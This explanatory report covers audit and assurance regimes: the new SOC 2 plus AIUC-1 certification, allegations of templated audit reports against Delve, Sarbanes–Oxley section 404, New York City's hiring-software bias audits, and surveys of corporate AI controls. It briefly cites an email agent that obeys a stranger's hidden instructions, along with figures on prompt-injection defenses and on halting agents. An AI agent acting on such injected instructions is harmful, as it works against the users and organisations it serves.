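In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch should come in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

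In making these changes, auditors started with a familiar format and added a test that the new hazard requires. This is evidence that they don't always check only what they already know. It is too early to know whether certified agents will suffer fewer successful attacks.

### What an anonymous client alleged about Delve

Delve, a startup founded by two MIT dropouts, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. It advertised that AI could reduce months of work to days. Investors valued it at $300 million, and it said it had more than 1,700 customers.

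In the March 2026 article *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of the same name of faking compliance. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for a Delve client and compared notes with people at other clients. The article relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports.

The most widely repeated claim is that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The figure came from a search for particular sentences. A sentence about security software on employees' devices and a garbled one about cloud infrastructure each appeared in 493 reports, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. Reports that share a sentence may still differ elsewhere. But DeepDelver also alleged that clients supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organization chart, and that Delve copied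 everything else from a template.

A more serious allegation is that the auditors' findings were written in advance. In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and controls, while the auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusions. DeepDelver found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict and test results, although the client had not yet filled in its description. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver said all of them contained the same tests and conclusions. Each report listed four controls as untestable because the relevant event had supposedly not happened. According to the reports, for instance, no client had suffered a security incident or lost a customer whose data it would have had to delete.

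DeepDelver also described one client's experience. Delve's software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, along with a finished risk assessment. The client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. Its public security page listed a penetration test and a data-recovery exercise that the client had not done. If this account is accurate, it is an extreme case of decoupling, Meyer and Rowan's term for formal structures that have little to do with an organization's work. The process still had some practical effect, since employees each spent about half an hour securing their laptops and taking screenshots to prove it.

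### Delve's reply and the state of the case

Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the final reports. It said similar wording was to be expected because many companies used the same set of controls, and that Delve's minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit. Clients could choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network.

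Templates could easily explain why hundreds of companies described a control in the same words, but they explain identical findings less well. If each of the 259 companies had a 90% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that none lost a customer would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. The shared finding is therefore very unlikely to be true of every company.

However, these were drafts, and an auditor could in principle have replaced the standard findings after doing real tests. DeepDelver argued that this didn't happen, partly because the drafts already contained an audit firm's license number and were ready to sign. The best way to settle the matter would be to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

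In early April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologized to customers for the inconvenience. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched audits, and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. It still denied fraud and said an attacker had bought its product under false pretenses to steal data. The previous December, Kaushik had told clients in an email reproduced by DeepDelver that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true if the attacker exploited the error.

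The startup program Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. The AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name, and would act against any members who had broken professional standards. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor or professional body appears to have announced charges or disciplinary findings, and the allegations remain unproven.

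### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

The company under audit normally pays for the SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but its customers rely on the result. DeepDelver's account suggests that price can matter a lot to the company paying. Delve reportedly first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test.

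Suppose a careful audit costs a company $20,000 more than a careless one and would uncover faults that, once fixed, reduce the expected losses from a breach by $60,000. If $15,000 of that reduction benefits the company and $45,000 benefits its customers, the careful audit yields a net saving of $40,000 but leaves the company $5,000 worse off. A company that cares only about its own costs will choose the careful audit only if customers can tell the two reports apart and prefer the better one.

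Some customers evidently can spot a weak certificate. DeepDelver wrote that many large companies never looked at the report, but others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The client could not answer honestly and lost several deals. A company with a weak certificate can therefore lose sales to stricter buyers, although a small buyer may lack the staff to ask such questions.

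A compliance platform such as Delve can bring an auditing firm hundreds of clients by recommending it, which gives the firm a reason to avoid upsetting the platform as well as the company it is auditing. DeepDelver alleged that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's recent clients. One accounting firm now advertises that it doesn't depend on any such platform for business (in Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*).

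AIUC has a different incentive because it also insures AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes harm benefits from an accurate test. That incentive protects outsiders only as far as the insurance covers their losses, and AIUC may also want its certificate to be easy enough to earn that companies will buy it.

### A false certificate and a true one about the wrong hazard

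The Delve allegations describe false certificates, which state that an auditor tested controls when nobody did. A true certificate can also mislead if its criteria leave out the hazard that matters. The maker of an email agent could honestly pass a SOC 2 audit while the agent still obeyed a stranger's hidden instructions. Closing that gap requires better criteria, but auditors would still need policing to stop them from signing reports without doing the tests.

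The AICPA has begun to check more closely for false reports. US accounting firms already review one another's work, but a copied report can look normal when read alone. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance under which reviewers who see warning signs should compare several reports from the same firm, often about five. A firm's audits don't meet professional standards if it uses identical reports, risk assessments and tests because it hasn't considered each client's risks. Delve's defense that shared wording is normal would therefore not excuse an auditor who also copied the tests. A new firm can still issue reports before its first peer review, according to Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*.

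A buyer can check for both problems without waiting for the profession to act. The buyer can ask to see some of the evidence behind a certificate, such as the penetration-test report, to find out whether the certificate is false. Asking which attacks on the AI agent the auditor tried, and how many succeeded, can help the buyer find out whether it addresses the right hazard.

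## Two laws that required audits: Sarbanes–Oxley and New York City's hiring-software rule

Two laws that require audits give some idea of how much difference an enforcer makes. The accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports mostly police one another through peer review, much as they once did for audits of US public companies. After the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom published false accounts and collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board with the power to inspect and punish public companies' auditors, though it still left companies to pay those auditors themselves. New York City also requires outside audits of software that employers use to choose among job applicants, but the responsible city agency has checked very few of them.

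### What section 404 asks of managers and auditors

Section 404 of the act covers internal control over financial reporting, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its published accounts. For example, an employee might have to compare the company's books with its bank statements every month, and a manager might have to look into any difference. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes the section's two main parts. Under 404(a), the managers of every public company must assess these controls each year and publish their conclusion. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must test the controls and give a separate opinion. To test the bank statement check, the auditor might pick several months, confirm that the employee made the comparison, and ask what the manager did about any differences.

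A material weakness is a flaw in these controls, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility that nobody will prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time. An error is material if it would matter to investors, and a material weakness can exist before any error has happened. At a company that earns $50 million a year, a skipped bank comparison that could hide $10 million is probably a material weakness, while one that could hide only a few thousand dollars is a lesser deficiency. Managers who find even one material weakness can't report that their controls are effective.

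Sarbanes–Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees the auditors and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The board sets auditing standards, and its inspectors read the working papers from a selection of each firm's audits. Every year they inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they inspect other firms at least every three years. If an auditor signs an opinion without doing the tests, there is a real chance that an outsider will read the file. The board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison.

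### Whether the audits made accounts more reliable

Many public companies don't need an auditor's opinion on their controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2012, it exempted many newly listed companies, known as emerging growth companies, for up to five years. In 2020, the SEC extended the exemption to companies with up to $700 million in publicly held shares if their annual revenue is below $100 million. Managers of exempt companies must still assess their own controls, so comparing exempt companies with others gives a rough idea of what the outside auditor adds.

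One common measure is how often companies restate their accounts, or correct figures they have already published. The SEC calculated the yearly rate of material restatements for 2014 to 2016, and GAO reproduced the results.

| Type of company | Publicly held shares | Auditor's opinion on controls | Average yearly restatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging growth | Varies | Not required | 4.0% |
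| Other small companies | Under $75 million | Not required | 2.5% |
| Medium-sized | $75 million to $700 million | Required | 2.7% |
| Large | $700 million or more | Required | 1.5% |

Emerging growth companies had the highest restatement rate, but they are also younger, and young companies may make more mistakes whether or not anyone audits their controls. The other small companies restated about as often as medium-sized ones, which suggests that the audits made little difference. But companies restate only the errors that someone finds. If auditors who test controls find more errors, audited companies could have more accurate accounts and still restate just as often.

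Data over a longer period look less favorable to the exemption. According to the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, whose figures GAO also reported, exempt companies made up 49% of companies in 2021 but issued 77% of all restatements. That year was unusual because 60% of those restatements came from shell companies formed to buy other businesses. In 2023, exempt companies still issued 62% of restatements.

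In GAO's own review of 100 restatements, managers at 93 of the companies said that their controls had been ineffective. This is not strong evidence that weak controls cause errors, because GAO looked only at companies that had already restated their accounts, without comparing them with others, and managers who have just admitted a large error can hardly claim that their controls worked. Critics raised the same objection to Power's book on auditing.

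*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to report ineffective controls. The paper estimates that these companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they left the problems unfixed, and that a $935 million fall in the value of their shares was delayed because investors did not know about the problems. The two figures shouldn't simply be added together, because when a share price falls late, people who buy in the meantime lose money but the people who sell to them gain. The lost operating performance alone was almost twice the savings, though that figure is an estimate, since nobody had audited these companies' controls to find out which ones were weak.

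### How often auditors gave a warning

An auditor's opinion on controls is most useful if it warns investors before a company's accounts turn out to be wrong. One study that GAO reviewed looked at companies that had restated their accounts. At 34% of them, auditors had criticized the controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received favorable opinions, which auditors revised only after the problems became public. Another study looked at 127 frauds and found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 of them (28%).

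Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of companies have seriously wrong accounts, and that auditors criticize the controls at 34% of those companies and 5% of the rest. A clean opinion then lowers the chance that a company's accounts are wrong from 3% to 2.1%, while a critical opinion raises it to about 17%. The critical opinion would be a valuable warning to an investor, but the clean opinion, which most companies receive, would provide only a little reassurance.

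The value of a warning is uncertain. The study of 127 frauds found that material weaknesses predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. But the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, found in 2024 that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements. Both findings could be true, because fraud was behind only about 3% of restatements in the center's data for 2013 to 2022.

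### The cost, and the risks the audits left out

When a company loses its exemption, its audit fees rise by a median of $219,000, or 13%, according to GAO's analysis of 98 companies. Larger companies pay more overall, but the cost is a bigger share of a small company's assets. The money could otherwise go to research. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that audits of controls may reduce innovation at young firms.

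Critics also say the audits produce too much paperwork. At the same hearing, Cunningham (2025) argued that the act "too often prioritizes process over performance". One company director told GAO that auditors spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The director blamed the PCAOB's demands for documents, but PCAOB officials replied that the board's standard had not changed since 2007. This is one company's experience, but an auditor whose files an inspector may read has reason to write more down, whether or not the extra records help prevent errors.

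A favorable audit of these controls is also little evidence that a business is sound. A bank can accurately report that it borrowed heavily to buy billions of dollars in mortgage investments, and still fail when house prices fall. Lehman Brothers reported effective controls at the end of its 2007 financial year, and its auditor agreed. The bank went bankrupt in September 2008 after heavy losses on property investments. A bankruptcy examiner later found that Lehman had also used an accounting device to make its debts look up to $50 billion smaller at the end of a quarter. Correct accounts would have shown investors the risk but would not have removed it. Section 404 did not require the auditor to decide whether Lehman had borrowed too much.

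The SEC now wants fewer companies to need these audits. According to Journal of Accountancy, its staff advised against widening the exemption in 2011, when about 60% of companies already had it. In May 2026, the commission proposed exempting companies with less than $2 billion in publicly held shares, along with all newly listed companies for five years. The law professor Georgiev (2026) pointed out in a letter opposing the plan that about 81% of the US companies the commission analyzed would then not need an audit of their controls. According to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, the change would affect about 1,700 more companies and cost accounting firms over $400 million in fees. That is about $235,000 per company, close to the increase GAO measured when companies became subject to the audit. Auditors therefore have a large financial interest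 in keeping the rule, though this doesn't make their arguments for it wrong.

### The bias audit under Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers software that uses statistics or AI to help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates in New York City that it will use the software. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

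The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio. The auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the software selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. In this invented example, the software chooses which of 900 applicants to invite to an interview.

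| Group | Applicants | Invited | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.83 |
| C | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

Comparing selection rates this way is much older than the software. In 1978, US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which included the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat this as evidence that the hiring procedure has an adverse impact on that group. In the example, four-fifths of 30% is 24%, so Group C falls below the threshold and Group B does not. Four more invitations would bring Group C up to 24%.

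Under the 1978 guidelines, the ratio was the start of an inquiry. If a hiring procedure had an adverse impact, the employer could still defend it by showing that it measured something the job required. Local Law 144 adopted the ratio but not the four-fifths threshold or this second step. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking the city's law, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. So New York adopted the part of the old control that was easiest to calculate from records.

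The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. New York City's requirement would remain because the city's own rules define the ratio.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

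The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so software that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could receive a perfect ratio. The audit also doesn't test whether the software can identify good workers. A program that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group if enough people applied. The ratio also excludes people who never applied, perhaps because the employer's advertisements didn't reach them.

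Combining data from several employers, which the city's rules sometimes allow in an audit, can hide bias too. Suppose the same software invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, an impact ratio of 0.60. At another company, it invites 30 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. Across both companies, it invites 80 of 200 men and 78 of 200 women, a reassuring ratio of 0.98. Small samples can suggest bias where there is none. If the software invites 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is only 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

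Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a firm that sells such audits, describe similar problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list the data requirements, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself among the challenges that lawmakers elsewhere should consider. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same product in quite different ways.

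### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked how employers had responded to the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices, much as a job applicant might. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it without being covered, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. A company that treats the software's score as one of several equally important factors needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give the score, and the recruiters may not know themselves.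 Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) likewise concludes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. This discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. In nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported impact ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

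### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the auditor's independence or the data.

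The department had taken its 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. Its check therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not find employers that used the software but posted no audit.

For other violations, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have had limited use, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software contributed to the decision, especially if the employer failed to post the notice.

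The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to ask companies for demonstrations of their software. But it said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, cited limited resources, and declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

The size of the penalty matters less when detection is this unlikely. At $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year could cost an employer $547,500. Suppose a bias audit costs $20,000. An employer that cared only about money would skip the audit if it thought the chance of paying the full penalty was below about 3.7%. An estimate that low would have seemed reasonable in the law's first two years.

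### Why the two laws had different effects

The laws differ in more than enforcement. Public companies had been publishing audited accounts for decades before 2002, and they have shareholders who sue when the figures are wrong. Local Law 144 is new, and a small city agency enforces it. The Sarbanes–Oxley exemption provides the most direct evidence about outside checks, because managers at exempt companies still had to assess the same kinds of controls as everyone else. If Ge and colleagues are right, removing the auditor's check was enough to let some of them leave serious weaknesses unreported.

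Who decides which companies the law covers may have mattered even more in New York. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, an outsider can use public companies' share values and revenue to work out which ones need an audit of controls, then check whether each one filed it. Companies can try to stay under a threshold, but they can't declare themselves exempt, which also matters for outside audits of frontier AI developers. In New York, inspectors would first have to learn how each employer used its software. The city could make their job easier by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it didn't need one. The city could then investigate and punish false statements.

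The audits also differ in how closely they relate to the harm they are meant to prevent. Section 404 is supposed to prevent false accounts, and when a company restates its accounts, investors, inspectors and researchers learn that something went wrong and can investigate what the auditor missed. The impact ratio measures one possible form of discrimination, but nothing comparable to a restatement reveals that a published ratio was wrong or that the software rejected qualified people. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more published ratios, but it would not protect older or disabled applicants unless the city also changed what auditors had to test.

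New York may soon provide better evidence. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring software they use in case the department investigates. If many more employers post audits while the law stays the same, that would suggest weak enforcement had kept the number down. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such software affects employees, which could help the council decide whether the impact ratio is the right measure.

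## The AI controls companies report having built

New York's hiring law covers one use of AI. For most other uses, companies largely choose their own controls, and most evidence about their choices comes from surveys. If organizations extend familiar controls to a new hazard before they build new ones, companies that use AI should report more policies, logs and access rules than controls designed for AI. Some surveys show roughly this pattern, but one shows almost the reverse.

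Nearly all the surveys' sponsors sell products or services, such as software, audits, advice or training, that worrying results make more attractive. Their figures may still be accurate, but the sponsors chose the questions and the headlines. The surveys also rely on what people say about their own employers, not on tests of the controls.

### Why data exposure is the leading worry

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals, conducted in summer 2025. Google, which sells cloud and AI services, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Data exposure, such as an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot, was the top AI security concern for 52% of respondents. Another 16% named regulatory compliance. Only 12% named damage to a model's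 integrity, where someone tampers with the model, and 10% named data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The alliance concluded that many organizations were treating AI security as an extension of their existing privacy and governance work and overlooking threats specific to AI.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The question was about worries, and a company's controls may not match its worries. Each respondent apparently named only one top concern, so someone who chose data exposure might have ranked poisoning a close second. Data exposure may also be the right top concern for most of these organizations. Seventy percent of them used OpenAI's GPT models and 48% used Google's Gemini. OpenAI and Google train those models, so poisoned training data is mainly their problem, whereas an organization's employee can leak a customer's records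 on the first day it uses a model.

Privacy also comes first in research that no vendor sells. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI, but academics took part in 87% of the studies. Four studies compared how practitioners ranked goals such as privacy, fairness, transparency and safety. Privacy came first in all four, while fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two.

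Deng and colleagues link the priority of privacy to existing law. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Their main concern was privacy, because of the European Union's data protection regulation and a similar law in California. They were usually thinking of software in general rather than AI. If this is right, companies later applied to AI the staff, procedures and vocabulary they had acquired because of laws written for an earlier hazard.

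However, one of the four studies also surveyed a representative sample of the US population, who gave privacy more weight than the practitioners did. Most of those people had presumably never worked under a privacy compliance program. Companies may therefore put privacy first partly because their customers care about it, and comparing rankings alone can't separate that reason from the influence of the law.

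### Which controls security chiefs report

A survey of the controls companies have addresses the question more directly than a survey of their worries. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers by IANS, which sells research and advice to these executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them. IANS described security teams as "adding controls to existing tools and writing policies for technology already in use".

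| Control | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A separate AI policy | 66% |
| A register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Web filtering to find or block unapproved AI sites | 56% |
| Logging and monitoring of prompts | 31% |
| Regular review of device or network logs for AI use | 29% |
| Rules in data-loss software that flag AI-related leaks | 28% |
| Detection of prompt injection and defenses against it | 19% |
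| AI red teaming, in which testers attack the system | 16% |
| Filtering of the AI's output | 15% |
| Software accounts included in access reviews | 14% |

The most common controls in the table fit the claim that companies adopt familiar controls first. Companies have for years written policies, blocked websites and kept lists of approved software. Three of the four least common controls are specific to AI, including the defense against hidden instructions, which the company with the email agent needed.

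Age does not explain the last row. In an access review, a company checks who can use which system and removes permissions that people no longer need. Companies have done this for decades, yet only 14% of those surveyed include the accounts that software uses, such as an AI agent's login. The three most common controls may be common because a company can write a policy, start a register or block a category of websites once, and then show the result to an auditor. Most of the other controls require continuing work. For example, 60% of companies keep a register, but only 23% periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory. A preference for controls that are easy to show an auditor would explain this, but so would a shortage of staff.

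Some of the gap exists because the newer controls are immature and barely available as products. About 71% of companies had never adversarially tested their AI systems, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority. IANS points out that red teaming often requires custom work and that prompt-based attacks can be hard to detect.

Most of these companies are nevertheless exposed to prompt injection. IANS reports that 74% of companies' AI environments draw data from outside sources. If that figure describes the same 113 companies, at least 55% of them connect AI to outside data without a defense against prompt injection (74% minus the 19% that have one). Some of those connections may be to trusted databases, which carry less risk than emails from strangers.

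### The survey that found the opposite

AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) is the best evidence against the claim. AuditBoard, which sells compliance software, and the research firm Panterra surveyed more than 400 people who work in governance, risk and compliance. The most common controls were monitoring of AI use (45%), risk assessments (44%) and evaluations of other companies' models (40%). Fewer respondents reported logs of AI use (28%), documentation of models (25%) or access controls for AI systems (23%). AuditBoard concluded that many companies were attempting the hardest parts of governance before they had the basics in place.

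Monitoring was 22 percentage points more common than access control. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because random error in a sample of 400 is about five points either way. If companies simply extended what they already knew, logging and access control should have led the list, because they are among the most familiar controls in computer security.

Other surveys support the result for access control. IANS's figure of 14% is also low, though it covers a narrower practice. Dataconomy reports on a survey of 235 security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, a company that sells software for managing logins and permissions. AI tools could reach core business systems at 71% of their organizations, but only 16% governed that access effectively. Saviynt benefits from this finding, but AuditBoard and IANS don't sell the same product and found similar results. The two surveys that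 covered logging also produced similar figures, 28% and 31%.

One way to reconcile AuditBoard's figures with the claim is to look at who answered. Compliance staff assess risks and evaluate suppliers every day, so the "advanced" controls may have been the familiar ones for these respondents, while logging was a job for the IT department. This is plausible, but if we call every common control familiar after seeing the results, no survey could count against the claim. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify the controls before collecting the answers.

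The wording may also have affected the results. AuditBoard wrote that companies were "investing in" monitoring and risk assessments but that far fewer had "implemented" logging and access controls. If the questionnaire made the same distinction, the comparison is partly between work in progress and finished work. Respondents may have understood the terms differently. At least 17% reported monitoring but no logging, although it is hard to monitor how employees use AI without keeping a log. Some of them may have counted a web filter as monitoring.

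A better explanation for access control may be that controlling an AI agent's access differs from controlling an employee's, though both go by the same name. A company's access system usually gives an employee the permissions that go with one job. An AI agent may work for dozens of employees with different permissions, or run under the login of whoever is using it, so someone must decide what it may do in each case. If so, companies favor controls that take little work to extend to AI, and a control's age is a poor predictor of that work.

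AuditBoard also asked what stood in the way of AI governance. Respondents named unclear ownership (44%), a lack of expertise (39%) and limited resources (34%), and fewer than 15% said the main problem was a lack of tools. The last figure is more believable because AuditBoard sells software and has no reason to understate the need for tools. It counts against the idea that companies are mostly waiting for the right software, but not against the broader idea that existing staff and procedures also shape which controls they choose.

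### Policies and whether companies follow them

Estimates of how many companies have an AI policy vary widely. PEX Network surveyed more than 200 professionals and found 43%, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*. IANS found 66%, but counted only separate AI policies. The accounting and consulting firm EY found 98% in a survey published in September 2026.

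EY surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, which helps explain the high figure. EY also has a clear interest in the subject because it sells AI accountability services. Jackson and McLain (2026) presented the results in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and one of them is deputy leader for AI in EY's assurance business in the Americas. In its summary of the findings, EY (2026) said that process and controls had failed to keep pace with AI.

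The detailed figures in Neely's (2026) *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* suggest that many of the policies are hard to enforce. Although 98% of the companies had a formal policy, 26% could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster.

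A policy that managers set aside when a deadline approaches looks like decoupling, but the bypassing also suggests that the process constrained managers somewhat, because nobody needs to get around a review that never delays anything. The figure also doesn't show how often this happened, since a company that skipped one review in a hundred would give the same answer as one that skipped them all.

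An earlier EY poll of 500 technology executives comes closer to measuring the extent. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* reports that only half of the firms let their ethics and governance leaders halt an unsafe project. In the other half, these leaders lack that power, much like Frimpong's advisory committee without a veto.

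The September survey was more encouraging about formal assurance reviews of AI deployments. Among organizations that held them, 92% said the reviews had found problems. Neely reports that the reviews also changed decisions about deployment, which purely ceremonial reviews would not do. But a company that has held many reviews can easily have found at least one problem. If each review had only a 12% chance of finding anything, a company that held 20 would still have a 92% chance of finding something (1 − 0.88²⁰). EY also sells such reviews. A more useful figure would be the share of all known serious faults that reviewers found before deployment.

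Few companies seem to have built their AI controls with an auditor in mind. Grant Thornton, which sells audits and advice, surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten were not confident they could pass an audit of their AI governance. Three-quarters of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had set no expectations for AI governance. If companies had chosen their controls mainly to satisfy auditors, more of them should have been confident of passing. The auditability explanation could still be right, because certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary and many companies have yet to face an AI audit.

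### Whether a company could stop its AI

Organizations need to be able to stop an AI system to control almost any hazard that unfolds over minutes or hours. In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association that sells training and credentials, asked 681 European professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy how quickly their organization could halt an AI system during a security incident. Fifty-nine percent didn't know, and 21% said within half an hour (*Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system*).

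A privacy specialist may not know how quickly the operations team can stop a compromised system, so the survey doesn't support ISACA's suggestion that at most organizations one could run unchecked for more than half an hour. Of the 41% who gave an answer other than "don't know", about half said they could stop the system within half an hour. It is still worrying that so many respondents didn't know, since they are among the people a company would call during an incident. Only 42% were confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators.

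A larger survey later in the year had much more encouraging results. Of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The two surveys asked different people different questions several months apart, so both could be accurate. But senior leaders may also assume that a stop procedure exists because they were once told so. A company can't halt an agent it doesn't know about, and in IANS's sample only 21% kept an inventory of the accounts that software uses. A drill would be a better test than either survey if it timed how long staff took to stop a harmless agent that was behaving oddly.

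Only 6% of the organizations in the EY and Oxford Economics survey had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. The familiarity and existing-tools explanations would predict the gap between this figure and the 65%. A company can revoke an agent's access with the same system it uses when an employee leaves, but undoing an agent's mistakes usually requires something new.

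The survey also has some evidence on whether the full set of controls works. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. But the 6% with the full set are only about 105 organizations. They may be better run in other ways, and their leaders may rate everything about their company more highly. The real difference could also be larger, because organizations with weak monitoring may have missed errors that took effect, which would make the 62% too high.

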